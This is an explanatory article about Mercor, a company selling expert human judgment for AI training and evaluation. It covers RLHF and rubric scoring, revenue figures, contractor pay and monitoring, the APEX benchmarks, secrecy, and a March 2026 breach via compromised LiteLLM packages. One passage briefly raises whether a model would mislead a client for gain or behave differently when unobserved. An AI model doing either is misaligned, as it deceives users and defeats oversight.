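# Mercor and the debate over paid human feedback in AI alignment

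## What does Mercor sell, and what does its growth show about the labs' need for human judgment?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers, programmers and other professionals to write and judge the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Three former high-school debating partners, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, founded it in 2023 to match programmers in India with American startups. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, the first client paid $500 a week for a developer and the founders kept about 30%. Mercor moved into AI through Scale AI, an older and much larger supplier of training data. According to 周 (2026), whose *揭秘Mercor* retells an interview the founders gave to one of their investors, Mercor recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI developers through Scale,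 then started selling to the developers directly after some of the contractors complained about payment and management. Its main customers are now the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and avoid what people would not accept. Several of its main methods start from human judgments. The financial accounts of Mercor, a staffing company, have therefore become evidence in a dispute about how much the labs still depend on people and whether hourly workers can supply what alignment needs.

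Mercor mainly sells experts' time. It charges customers a marked-up hourly rate for contractors, professionals who work by the hour or the task without being employees. Applicants complete a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, and some roles also require a written exercise. If a lab finds that its model is weak at a certain kind of contract analysis, it can have lawyers write new tasks that target that weakness. The work is used in post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from large bodies of text and shapes how it behaves. In the simplest case, an expert writes a complete answer and the model learns to imitate it, while the other cases require converting a judgment into a number.

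### How a judgment becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model toward outputs that people have judged better. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and an expert picks one. Nobody could pay experts to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developers use the experts' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how good people would find an output. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and a formula turns two such numbers into a prediction about the expert's choice:

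P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that experts will prefer A 73% of the time. Training then compares this prediction with the expert's choice. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, which is 0.31 if the expert picked A and 1.31 if the expert picked B. The scores therefore change much more when the expert picks the answer the model rated lower. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers in place of the experts. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

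The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so rewards of 9.2 and 8.2 would give the same 73%. A reward model of this kind learns which of two answers people like more. Its training includes no information about whether either answer is good enough to act on, or why the expert chose as they did. This matters little for small talk but is a problem for a contract or a diagnosis.

A rubric makes the reasons explicit. It is a weighted checklist, written for one task, of what a good answer must contain or avoid. Take an invented case in which a client wants a memo on whether it can still sue a supplier over faulty machinery. A lawyer might write three criteria:

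- the memo applies the correct limitation period (weight 5);
- it notices that a clause in the contract requires early notice of defects (weight 3);
- it tells the client what to do next, and by when (weight 2).

A memo that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. The lawyer also uses judgment to set the weights. If the notice clause would defeat the whole claim, a memo that misses it is close to worthless, and a lawyer who gave that criterion a 3 has trained the model with too high a score for that memo.

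The lawyer doesn't have to read the memos. A grader model, an AI model that scores outputs against a rubric, can score thousands of them for each hour the lawyer spent writing. In AI feedback, by contrast, a model makes the judgment itself, usually under written principles. On some Mercor projects, 周 reports, one contractor drafts the task and its rubric, and a second approves the draft or sends it back.

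The same rubric can be used to evaluate a model or to train it. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to measure a model, called a benchmark if it is published. The 0.7 goes into an average that people read, without changing the model. In training, the score is used to change the model. In one common method, the model writes several memos for the same client. If four of them score 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and training makes the first two kinds of memo more likely and the other two less likely. A task is no longer a fair test once a developer has trained on it, so labs need new tasks for each purpose, which is good for Mercor's business.

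Rubrics spread because much professional work cannot be checked automatically. A programmer can write unit tests to check whether a model's code works, but no program can decide alone whether a legal analysis cites the right provision, overlooks a serious risk or draws a conclusion its evidence supports. As labs moved from chatbots toward agents that draft contracts and build financial models, they needed people who could describe what a good result looks like in each field.

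### The money and the headcount

Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Foody announced in July 2026 that annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $2 billion in June. Sacra's *Mercor*, a second profile for investors, covers earlier years and gives estimates for later months.

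| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | | Sacra |
| February 2025 | $75 million | $2 billion | Contrary Research, Sacra |
| October 2025 | $450 million | $10 billion | Contrary Research, Riley |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | | Sacra |
| June 2026 | above $2 billion | | Riley |
| October–November 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | $20 billion | Sacra, Riley |

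Annualized figures overstate what a fast-growing company has earned, because they treat its best month as typical. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026), which draws on the company's financial documents, reports actual gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run.

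That report describes the revenue as "up 70% from all of last year". 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reported this as 70% year-on-year growth, which would be much more ordinary. The year-on-year reading can't be right, because 70% growth on the first half of 2025 would require about $361 million of revenue in those six months, and even six months at the October 2025 rate would have brought in only $225 million. So $361 million is roughly Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, and the company took in 1.7 times as much in half the time. Sacra reads the figure the same way.

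Gross revenue counts everything that customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors. About two thirds goes to the contractors, by 茄子's account, and the gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor therefore kept roughly $200 million of the $614 million. That amount matters more to an investor, but gross revenue is more useful for estimating how much labs will spend on human judgment, though it includes Mercor's cut.

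In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the announcement of the November funding, Foody (2026) puts Mercor's network at over five million experts and describes them as people whom the company pays to train the labs' models. But in May 2026 Mercor disclosed just over 30,000 weekly active contractors, who shared a little over $14 million, as 周 reports. That is under 1% of the network and about $470 per person, which suggests that many of them work part-time. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the network at more than 300,000 experts in September 2025, and Contrary Research counted more than 30,000 active contractors a month later. As far as such round figures allow a comparison, the number of active contractors hardly changed while the network grew more than fifteenfold in little over a year, so sign-ups mostly measure how many professionals would like this work.

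### How much of the growth is need?

Mercor's revenue shows that companies with the money and engineers to build substitutes keep buying expert judgment, and that they bought far more of it in 2026 than in 2025. The founders' note in Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* makes a stronger claim, that human intelligence, not compute, is the bottleneck for the leading labs. Spending can't settle whether that is true, because a cheap input can still hold up a project. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion*. Mercor's $614 million is tiny by comparison, but expert judgment may be cheap only because so many experts will sell it.

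Measuring how much human judgment improves a model requires training the same model with and without it. Labs presumably run such comparisons for themselves, but the public evidence is thinner. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranks first in the corporate-law part of APEX, Mercor's family of benchmarks, completing 26.6% of tasks on the first attempt. Mercor supplied both the training cases and the benchmark, and Sacra doesn't give the model's score before that training.

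The accounts also don't divide revenue by purpose. Contrary Research lists red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs, among the work for which labs need experts. Most of the catalog, though, concerns professional competence in tasks such as writing memos, making diagnoses and building financial models. Competence and safety overlap, since a model that invents a statute is both incompetent and untrustworthy. But the machinery memo's rubric doesn't cover whether the model would mislead the client if it gained by doing so, or whether it would behave the same way when nobody was checking. A lab could therefore triple its spending on legal and banking work without learning more about either question.

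Some of Mercor's growth may have come from Scale AI's former customers rather than from new demand. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped working with Scale, and Contrary Research names Mercor and its rival Surge AI among the suppliers that gained business as a result. Scale's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, more than twice Mercor's for all of 2025, so former Scale customers could in principle account for all of Mercor's growth that year. They cannot so easily account for its growth in 2026, because by June its annualized revenue was more than double Scale's total revenue for 2024. Mercor may also have taken business from other rivals, and only industry-wide figures would show how much of its growth came from the market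 expanding.

Two of Scale's biggest customers dropped it and carried on with its competitors. The labs therefore appear to need the work much more than they need any one supplier, and Mercor, which gets 91% of its revenue from one kind of customer, looks like the more dependent party. 周 argues instead that suppliers such as Mercor have begun to hold great power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because exclusive, effective data almost decides each round of competition between models. 周 also points out that labs run their own data teams and usually keep their training goals and most important evaluations close to their own researchers. Mercor's revenue therefore understates how much human judgment goes into frontier models, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

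### Synthetic data and simulated workplaces

Nvidia is a useful test of how much labs need human judgment, because it publishes how it trains its open models and relies heavily on synthetic data (data that models generate). NVIDIA (2026) describes the recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026. After initial training, Nvidia fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of code, mathematics, science and tool use, then applied reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, and used RLHF to improve how it converses. Human preference plays a modest part in this recipe. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also records an experiment in law, the field that Mercor holds up as needing human experts. Adding synthetic legal datasets to the initial training of a related model, Nemotron 3 Nano, raised its average accuracy on a stand-in for LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, from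 64.6 to 74.7.

But Nvidia has been buying more from Mercor. PYMNTS, citing The Information, puts the purchases at tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter of 2026, on top of data from Scale and another supplier, Turing. Nvidia's use of synthetic data and its use of paid judgment have both grown. The two may do different jobs, since the legal gain came in initial training and Mercor's contractors work mainly on later stages. It is unclear what the Mercor purchases contribute to the Nemotron recipe. Nvidia also owns part of Mercor, having joined its November funding round, which makes its purchases slightly weaker evidence of the market's need.

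Mercor has invested in a possible substitute. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practice. Foody had already invested in Deeptune, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) raises the question of a conflict of interest. Deeptune's simulated workplaces are reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the result. One for customer service might hold a queue of realistic tickets, the customers' histories and the company's refund policy, with automatic graders for accuracy, speed and compliance.

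Some researchers think that training environments could replace human feedback in certain settings, 茄子 reports, while Mercor maintains that experts will stay irreplaceable in high-stakes fields such as law. The way people build these environments suggests that the disagreement is partly about when human judgment is needed. For one fault-finding exercise that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs, hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and added chat histories, monitoring tools and a reference repair. They supplied all the human judgment in advance, so a model can attempt the exercise any number of times without more expert work. Environments therefore reduce the human labor behind each unit of training, but whether they reduce the total depends on how quickly the labs use up old tasks and want new ones.

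Mercor's forecast to investors does not predict that labs will need people less, although the company expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030 and large corporations to supply 57%. The same forecast puts total revenue at nearly $69 billion. At the rate of June 2026, the labs were spending about $1.8 billion a year with Mercor, so that spending would shrink only if their share of the $69 billion fell below 3%. The forecast is weak evidence about 2030 in any case, because it was part of a pitch to investors.

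Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for contractors, compared with about 67 cents in mid-2026. Either the company thinks it can charge a far higher markup on the same hours, or it expects to earn more from products that experts build once and customers use many times. The purchase of Deeptune fits the second explanation, as does the remark in Foody's announcement that Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

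## How reliable is the judgment of Mercor's contractors?

If a lawyer makes a mistake in a rubric, the grader model may repeat it thousands of times. Labs and Mercor keep most of this material private, so outsiders have to judge its quality from contractors' accounts of the work and the benchmarks Mercor has published.

The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's investigation, published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers across the data industry, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. That is a tiny sample, since about 30,000 people work for Mercor alone each week, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But many of the workers describe the same sequence of events, and documents support parts of it.

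### From the interview to the rubric

One worker, Katya, had trained for a career in content marketing, then found that AI had automated much of it. She came to Mercor through a LinkedIn post offering copywriting work at $45 an hour. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software.

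When Katya joined her first Mercor project, hundreds of people were already working on it. They wrote requests someone might make to a chatbot, the ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist defining that response. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it within the week. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. A third project was nearly identical to the first, except that she also had to find requests the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands rose while pay and time limits fell as a project went on.

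The monitoring program, Insightful, tracks working time to the second and records what contractors do on their computers. Workers told Dzieza that Mercor could deduct time the program classed as unproductive. A Mercor help page covers problems with Insightful and requests to raise the weekly cap on hours. A company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the tracking is meant to stop contractors from cutting corners, according to Futurism.

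Much of the disruption starts with the labs. A lab orders a batch of work, from chemists for example, then pauses the project while it tests whether the batch helped its model. It may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer to produce, and the supplier has to cut pay or make people work faster to stay within its estimate. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company also says it gives as much notice as possible, in a reply included in a screenwriter's essay, excerpted by Longreads (2026), about being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

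Some contractors do well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, and people who joined Mercor early said it paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes others who do the work alongside their regular jobs. A banker who does this in the evenings can refuse a bad deadline much more easily than someone saving for a deposit on an apartment, so two people with equal expertise may work under very different pressure.

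### Musen and the lawsuits

The best-documented dispute concerns Musen, a project for Meta in which contractors tagged the contents of Instagram videos. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that it employed about 5,000 people at its peak and that managers had told them it would run to the end of the year. Mercor ended it on November 11, 2025, citing "project scope changes" in an email seen by Business Insider. Contractors soon received offers to join a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One Musen worker wanted to boycott the new offer but couldn't afford to, according to AI Productivity.

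A graphic designer who moved to Nova told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same, but that Mercor had removed the team leads and the help channels. Thousands of people were left asking each other whether they could start. Katya, who also got the offer, suspected that Mercor was testing how far it could cut pay before the data got worse. Whatever Mercor intended, many of the same people did the same work before and after the change, so Mercor and Meta could roughly test its effect by comparing the two sets of tags. Neither has published such a comparison. Tagging videos is also very different from the expert work Mercor is known for, so the result would be weak evidence about the judgment of its lawyers.

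At $16 an hour, Nova paid less than the minimum wage in California and some other states. Minimum-wage law generally protects employees, and Mercor treats its workers as independent contractors. By March 2026 three class actions were challenging that classification. Another, White v. Mercor.io, filed in a Texas federal court on May 8, alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*), but a settlement doesn't decide whether workers were misclassified.

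The outcome could affect the data as well as contractors' pay. Mercor doesn't pay contractors between tasks, so it can keep thousands of them waiting and replace anyone immediately. If it had to pay them for that time, it would have more reason to keep a smaller group and train them for longer.

### What the pressure could do to the data

The accounts document what workers did under pressure. Apart from the use of chatbots, the effects on the data are mostly inference.

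A retail expert saw the time target for one kind of task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Chris, who used to write for reality television, turned Insightful off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. If many people do this, Mercor's records will understate how long good work takes, and managers who rely on them will set the next target too low. Contractors who refuse to work unpaid have to leave something out. For the machinery memo from the previous section, a lawyer can write the criterion about the limitation period from memory, but has to read the contract closely to find the notice clause. A rushed lawyer would probably leave the notice clause out of the rubric, and an equally rushed reviewer might not notice the omission.

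A weekly cap on hours may keep contractors from making judgments while tired. It also spreads the work over more people, so one person's quirks count for less, but each person gets less practice with the guidelines.

Contractors who fear removal have a reason to write what they expect a reviewer to accept. Workers complained to Dzieza that managers in their twenties gave contradictory instructions, and Chris described requests for guidance that got a corgi meme and the words "Use your judgment" in reply. An experienced lawyer who thinks the guidelines are wrong can comply or argue and risk losing the project. Nobody has measured how often contractors comply against their own judgment. If they often do, they will agree more with reviewers without producing better rubrics.

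Some projects accept a task only if the current model fails it. This directs expensive effort to real weaknesses, but a model can also fail because the request is ambiguous or the rubric demands something unreasonable. Unfair tasks are easier to write than hard ones, and the temptation to write them grows as models improve. A linguist who used to submit three or four rubrics a week could manage only one by late 2025, because the model kept finding the right papers, even on obscure languages.

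Some of Mercor's contractors are known to have used chatbots for their work. The retail expert, with her target down to three and a half hours, turned off the tracker and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Mercor's spokeswoman said that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reprints the Journal's report, includes the same admission. How common this is remains unknown, since Mercor presumably catches the careless ones. A lab that buys such ratings is unknowingly paying an expert's hourly rate for AI feedback, and may use that feedback to check the same model that produced it.

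### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that tiredness or haste flips each rating at random 20% of the time. A then gets four fifths of the votes it should have had and one fifth of those that B should have had:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

So 74% of the ratings still favor A. In the reward-model formula from the previous section, 90% corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two scores and 74% to a gap of about 1.05. The reward model learns a preference about half as strong, but still for the right answer. Random errors don't change which answer scores higher as long as they flip fewer than half the ratings.

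Noise is a bigger problem when the answers are close. If only 55% of careful raters prefer A, the same errors bring that down to 53%, and a lab needs nearly three times as many ratings to detect the difference. But the lab can buy those extra ratings, and the noise will average out.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias that many raters share. Suppose answer B is longer and looks more thorough than answer A, but contains a legal error. Half the raters are short of time, judge by appearance and pick B. The other half read carefully, and 90% of them pick A. A then gets only 45% of the ratings, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Ten times as many ratings, collected under the same conditions, would only make the lab more confident in the 45% figure. In this example, the majority prefers B once more than about 44% of raters judge by appearance.

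Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve the problem, because a biased group can look slightly more reliable than a careful one. Two careful raters drawn at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If nine raters in ten took the shortcut instead, A would get 9% of the ratings and two random raters would agree about 84% of the time.

Misclicks and lapses of attention are mostly random. The more worrying problems that workers describe are common time targets, unclear guidelines and the use of a popular chatbot, because these bias many people's judgments in the same direction. Labs test each batch of data on a model, which is a real safeguard because it should expose data that has no effect on the model. But these tests will miss a bias that the lab's evaluations share, and the evaluations may share it if they were written by people working under similar conditions.

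### The work that outsiders can inspect

Mercor's benchmarks give a better view of the finished product. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of written professional work, later enlarged as APEX-v1-extended. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models work through files and software in a simulated firm.

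| | APEX-v1-extended | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 held out, 100 open | 480, all open |
| Fields | Banking, consulting, law, primary care | Banking, consulting, law |
| Experts | 137 | 256 |
| Check on rubrics | Review by other experts | Review, plus other experts redoing 96 tasks |
| Check on grader | 89% agreement with experts for an earlier panel; no new check reported | 98.5% agreement with experts |
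| Top score at launch | 67.0% of criteria met | 24.0% of tasks fully completed |

Conditions on the first APEX look better than those that Dzieza's interviewees describe. Candidates who passed an interview took a paid test, one to two hours long, in writing prompts and rubrics. Only people who did exceptionally well could become reviewers, and reviewers approved 200 of the 300 prompts that contributors started. Mercor can evidently run a careful process, but this doesn't show whether it does so on an ordinary order with a deadline.

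One published task is to write a memo to a dead musician's heir about who owns three albums. Its 22 criteria include a 1,500-word limit and the conclusion that the albums were not works made for hire, even though the contract calls them that. The APEX score is the percentage of criteria passed, so the word limit counts as much as the central legal conclusion. The grader model can count words, but it relies entirely on the expert who wrote the criterion to get the law right.

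Mercor graded the first version with a panel of three models, taking the majority verdict on each criterion. The panel agreed with human experts on 89% of 5,818 grades, ranging from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in consulting. Nobody had reviewed the human grades, so some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes. The panel also corrected for large differences in strictness. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own answers 50.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answers 59.4%. The extended version replaced the panel with a single grader, and Fennelly and colleagues report no new comparison with human grades. The ranking of models may well be reliable, but a score such as 67.0% depends partly on the grader.

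APEX-Agents has a stronger check. Experts spent five to ten days playing the staff of an invented project, producing an average of 166 files for each of 33 "worlds", then wrote tasks, reference answers and short rubrics containing only essential requirements. Other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch. Their attempts exposed a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or labeling in 10% of cases. Mercor fixed these and looked for similar faults elsewhere, but nobody independently attempted the other 384 tasks. The faults had survived several rounds of review in a showcase project whose experts averaged 12.9 years of experience, which suggests that routine work contains more.

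The grader made 11 mistakes on 747 human-labeled criteria. Its 98.5% accuracy is impressive, since always answering "failed" would have been right 71.6% of the time. But small errors add up, because a task counts as complete only if every criterion passes. The grader wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that answers had met, and at that rate it would fail a perfect answer to a four-criterion task about 7% of the time. It made no such mistakes on the 480 reference answers, so it probably makes them less often in clear cases.

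These figures measure whether a grader applies a criterion as an expert would, which is easier than deciding what the criteria should be. Scale AI's PRBench, a rubric benchmark for law and finance, also had independent experts check its criteria. OpenAI's GDPval tested something closer to the underlying judgment by having professionals compare finished pieces of work from their own fields without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A rubric fixes one expert's view of quality in advance, so much of the disagreement that GDPval recorded doesn't show up, even though no one has resolved it. The gap between 71% and 98.5% therefore doesn't mean that Mercor's experts are better.

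### Supplier and examiner

Mercor sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks, and Foody is a co-author of both papers. A benchmark on which the best models fail most banking tasks can also help Mercor sell banking data. Mercor could produce such a benchmark without being dishonest, through its choice of what to test and how hard to make it. Experts writing tasks for APEX-Agents could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder in response. The top score of 24.0% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a banker's work AI could do at the time.

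The same practice may have affected the ranking. The three models that the experts tested tasks against all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while the two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash at 24.0% and GPT-5.2 at 23.0%, were not used in that testing. The leaders may be better models, but choosing tasks that particular models fail would produce the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was also the grader. Vidgen and colleagues checked whether it favored its own responses and found that it had wrongly passed them on one of 84 criteria, in line with the results for other models.

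A customer's score could also rise because its training data came from the same pool of experts, who follow the same conventions about what a rubric rewards. Sacra reports that a Mercor-trained model ranked first in corporate law, completing 26.6% of tasks. The best law score when APEX-Agents launched was 25.9%. If both figures come from the same test, the lead is 0.7 points, and Vidgen and colleagues advise caution about any difference below one point.

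The launch scores are about a year old and a poor guide to current models. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which cites research from August 2026, includes the APEX tests in a list meant to favor benchmarks that frontier models have not yet saturated. Mercor required at least 25 public tasks for most of the list, but included its own tests because it has access to their held-out prompts.

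Mercor has partly answered the objection by publishing every APEX-Agents prompt, rubric, reference answer and file, along with the software for running the test. A law professor can therefore dispute a criterion, and a rival can rerun the ranking with another grader. But labs can also train on the published tasks, which makes high scores harder to trust over time. APEX-v1-extended reduces this risk by holding out 400 cases, but outsiders can inspect only the 100 open ones and must trust Mercor to keep the rest out of the data it sells. They would not need to trust Mercor on this point if an independent body held the private cases and ran the tests, as one could.

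## What does secrecy about this work protect, and what does it hide?

Frontier labs have a good reason to keep test questions private. Suppose a model can complete 40% of the tasks in a 500-task evaluation. If 100 of those tasks get into its training data and it learns the answers, its expected score rises to 52% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40%), though it has become no better at the work.

Training tasks and rubrics are sensitive because they show what a lab is working on. A rival that saw several thousand new tasks about insurance claims could guess which product was coming, and could also train on them. In a September 2026 guide, Mercor described using 1,928 tasks written by its specialists to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the model's success rate on a separate 480-task benchmark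 rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The benchmark is probably Mercor's own APEX-Agents, which has the same number of tasks, but the result still suggests that anyone who obtained a few thousand such tasks could use them to improve a model.

Contractors agree to keep their work confidential, and many know the buyer only as "the client". This can make their judgments fairer, because a rater who doesn't know whose model wrote an answer can't favor that company. But contractors also need to know what an answer is for. Someone writing a memo about the faulty machinery can assume some legal knowledge if it is for a law firm, but has to explain what a limitation period is, and perhaps advise hiring a lawyer, if it is for the owner of a small factory. Contractors who know neither the client nor the product depend on the project's guidelines for this, and some of the workers Dzieza interviewed complained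 of contradictory instructions.

People who use the finished model know even less. Someone who asks it for legal advice can't find out whether experienced lawyers or recent graduates wrote the standards used to train it, what instructions they followed, or who decided when two of them disagreed. Some labs publish broad principles for their models but keep the working guidelines for paid projects private. A lab could release much of this information without exposing its tasks. Mercor's APEX-Agents paper gives the number of experts, their average experience and the method of review, and a lab could publish the same facts about its contractors when it releases a model.

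Outside inspection can find serious faults. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, after examining 138 of its problems and finding substantive flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that its models kept failing, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, these flaws got past the human reviewers who screened every problem before the benchmark came out. A private test can have the same faults, and far fewer people can notice them.

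虎嗅网 also repeats claims from unnamed sources that some suppliers pay experts to vouch for synthetic data, and that some developers buy test questions to raise their benchmark scores. These are rumors about the industry in general, and nothing links them to Mercor. Outsiders can't easily confirm or refute them while contracts and datasets stay private.

### The breach of March 2026

The attack that reached Mercor began with other companies' software. A group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from computers that ran them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates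 their release to March 27. That must be too late, because Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers had already frozen new releases on March 25. March 24 is more likely.

On March 30 another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. The company confirmed the next day that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it and thousands of other firms. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and hired outside investigators, but she did not immediately answer questions about the hackers' claims. Within days Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, but kept its projects running.

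| Point | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM compromise affected Mercor | Mercor |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor | Wired; Meta made no public comment |
| Hackers took about four terabytes | Lapsus$ |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | Plaintiffs suing Mercor |

The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated it.

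Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of contractors' video interviews and identity documents. The interviews and documents make up nearly three quarters of the claimed total of just over four terabytes. The list has no separate entry for the labs' tasks or rubrics, but they could still be included because text files are small. A million rubrics of 10 kilobytes each would take up only 10 gigabytes and could easily fit inside the database.

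Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that the leak had made every major lab's training data available to China, and called it "a major national security issue" worth billions. Wired reported that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter argues that expert data is important enough to deserve federal protection, but also says it is unclear how much annotated data or information about the labs' methods leaked. The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a nonexclusive copy, which is less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day. Kannegieter considers that a bargain, but the low price could also mean that the hackers had little of the labs' work to sell. Tan's estimate would make sense if the hackers had taken most of Mercor's projects, but nobody has shown that they did.

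Several contractors sued Mercor on April 1, and HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California. A press report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre put the total at seven or more. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. One suit also accuses Mercor of illegally sharing background checks with its partners. If the screenshots did leak, they may also show the labs' confidential tasks, which contractors had open while they worked. Mercor's monitoring of its workers may therefore have created a second copy of the material the labs most wanted to protect.

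Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July 22, according to 茄子. In November, 虎嗅网 still listed the pause and the class actions among Mercor's problems. Mercor kept growing despite the breach. Meta may have found it easier to leave than other customers would because it owns part of Scale AI.

### Chinese customers

A supplier can also pass on what it knows by selling to a lab's competitors. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (The Information, November 2026) cites two people with knowledge of the plan who said Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more customers there, including Chinese model developers. In December the founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to China. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients, said they account for less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy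 OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes report.

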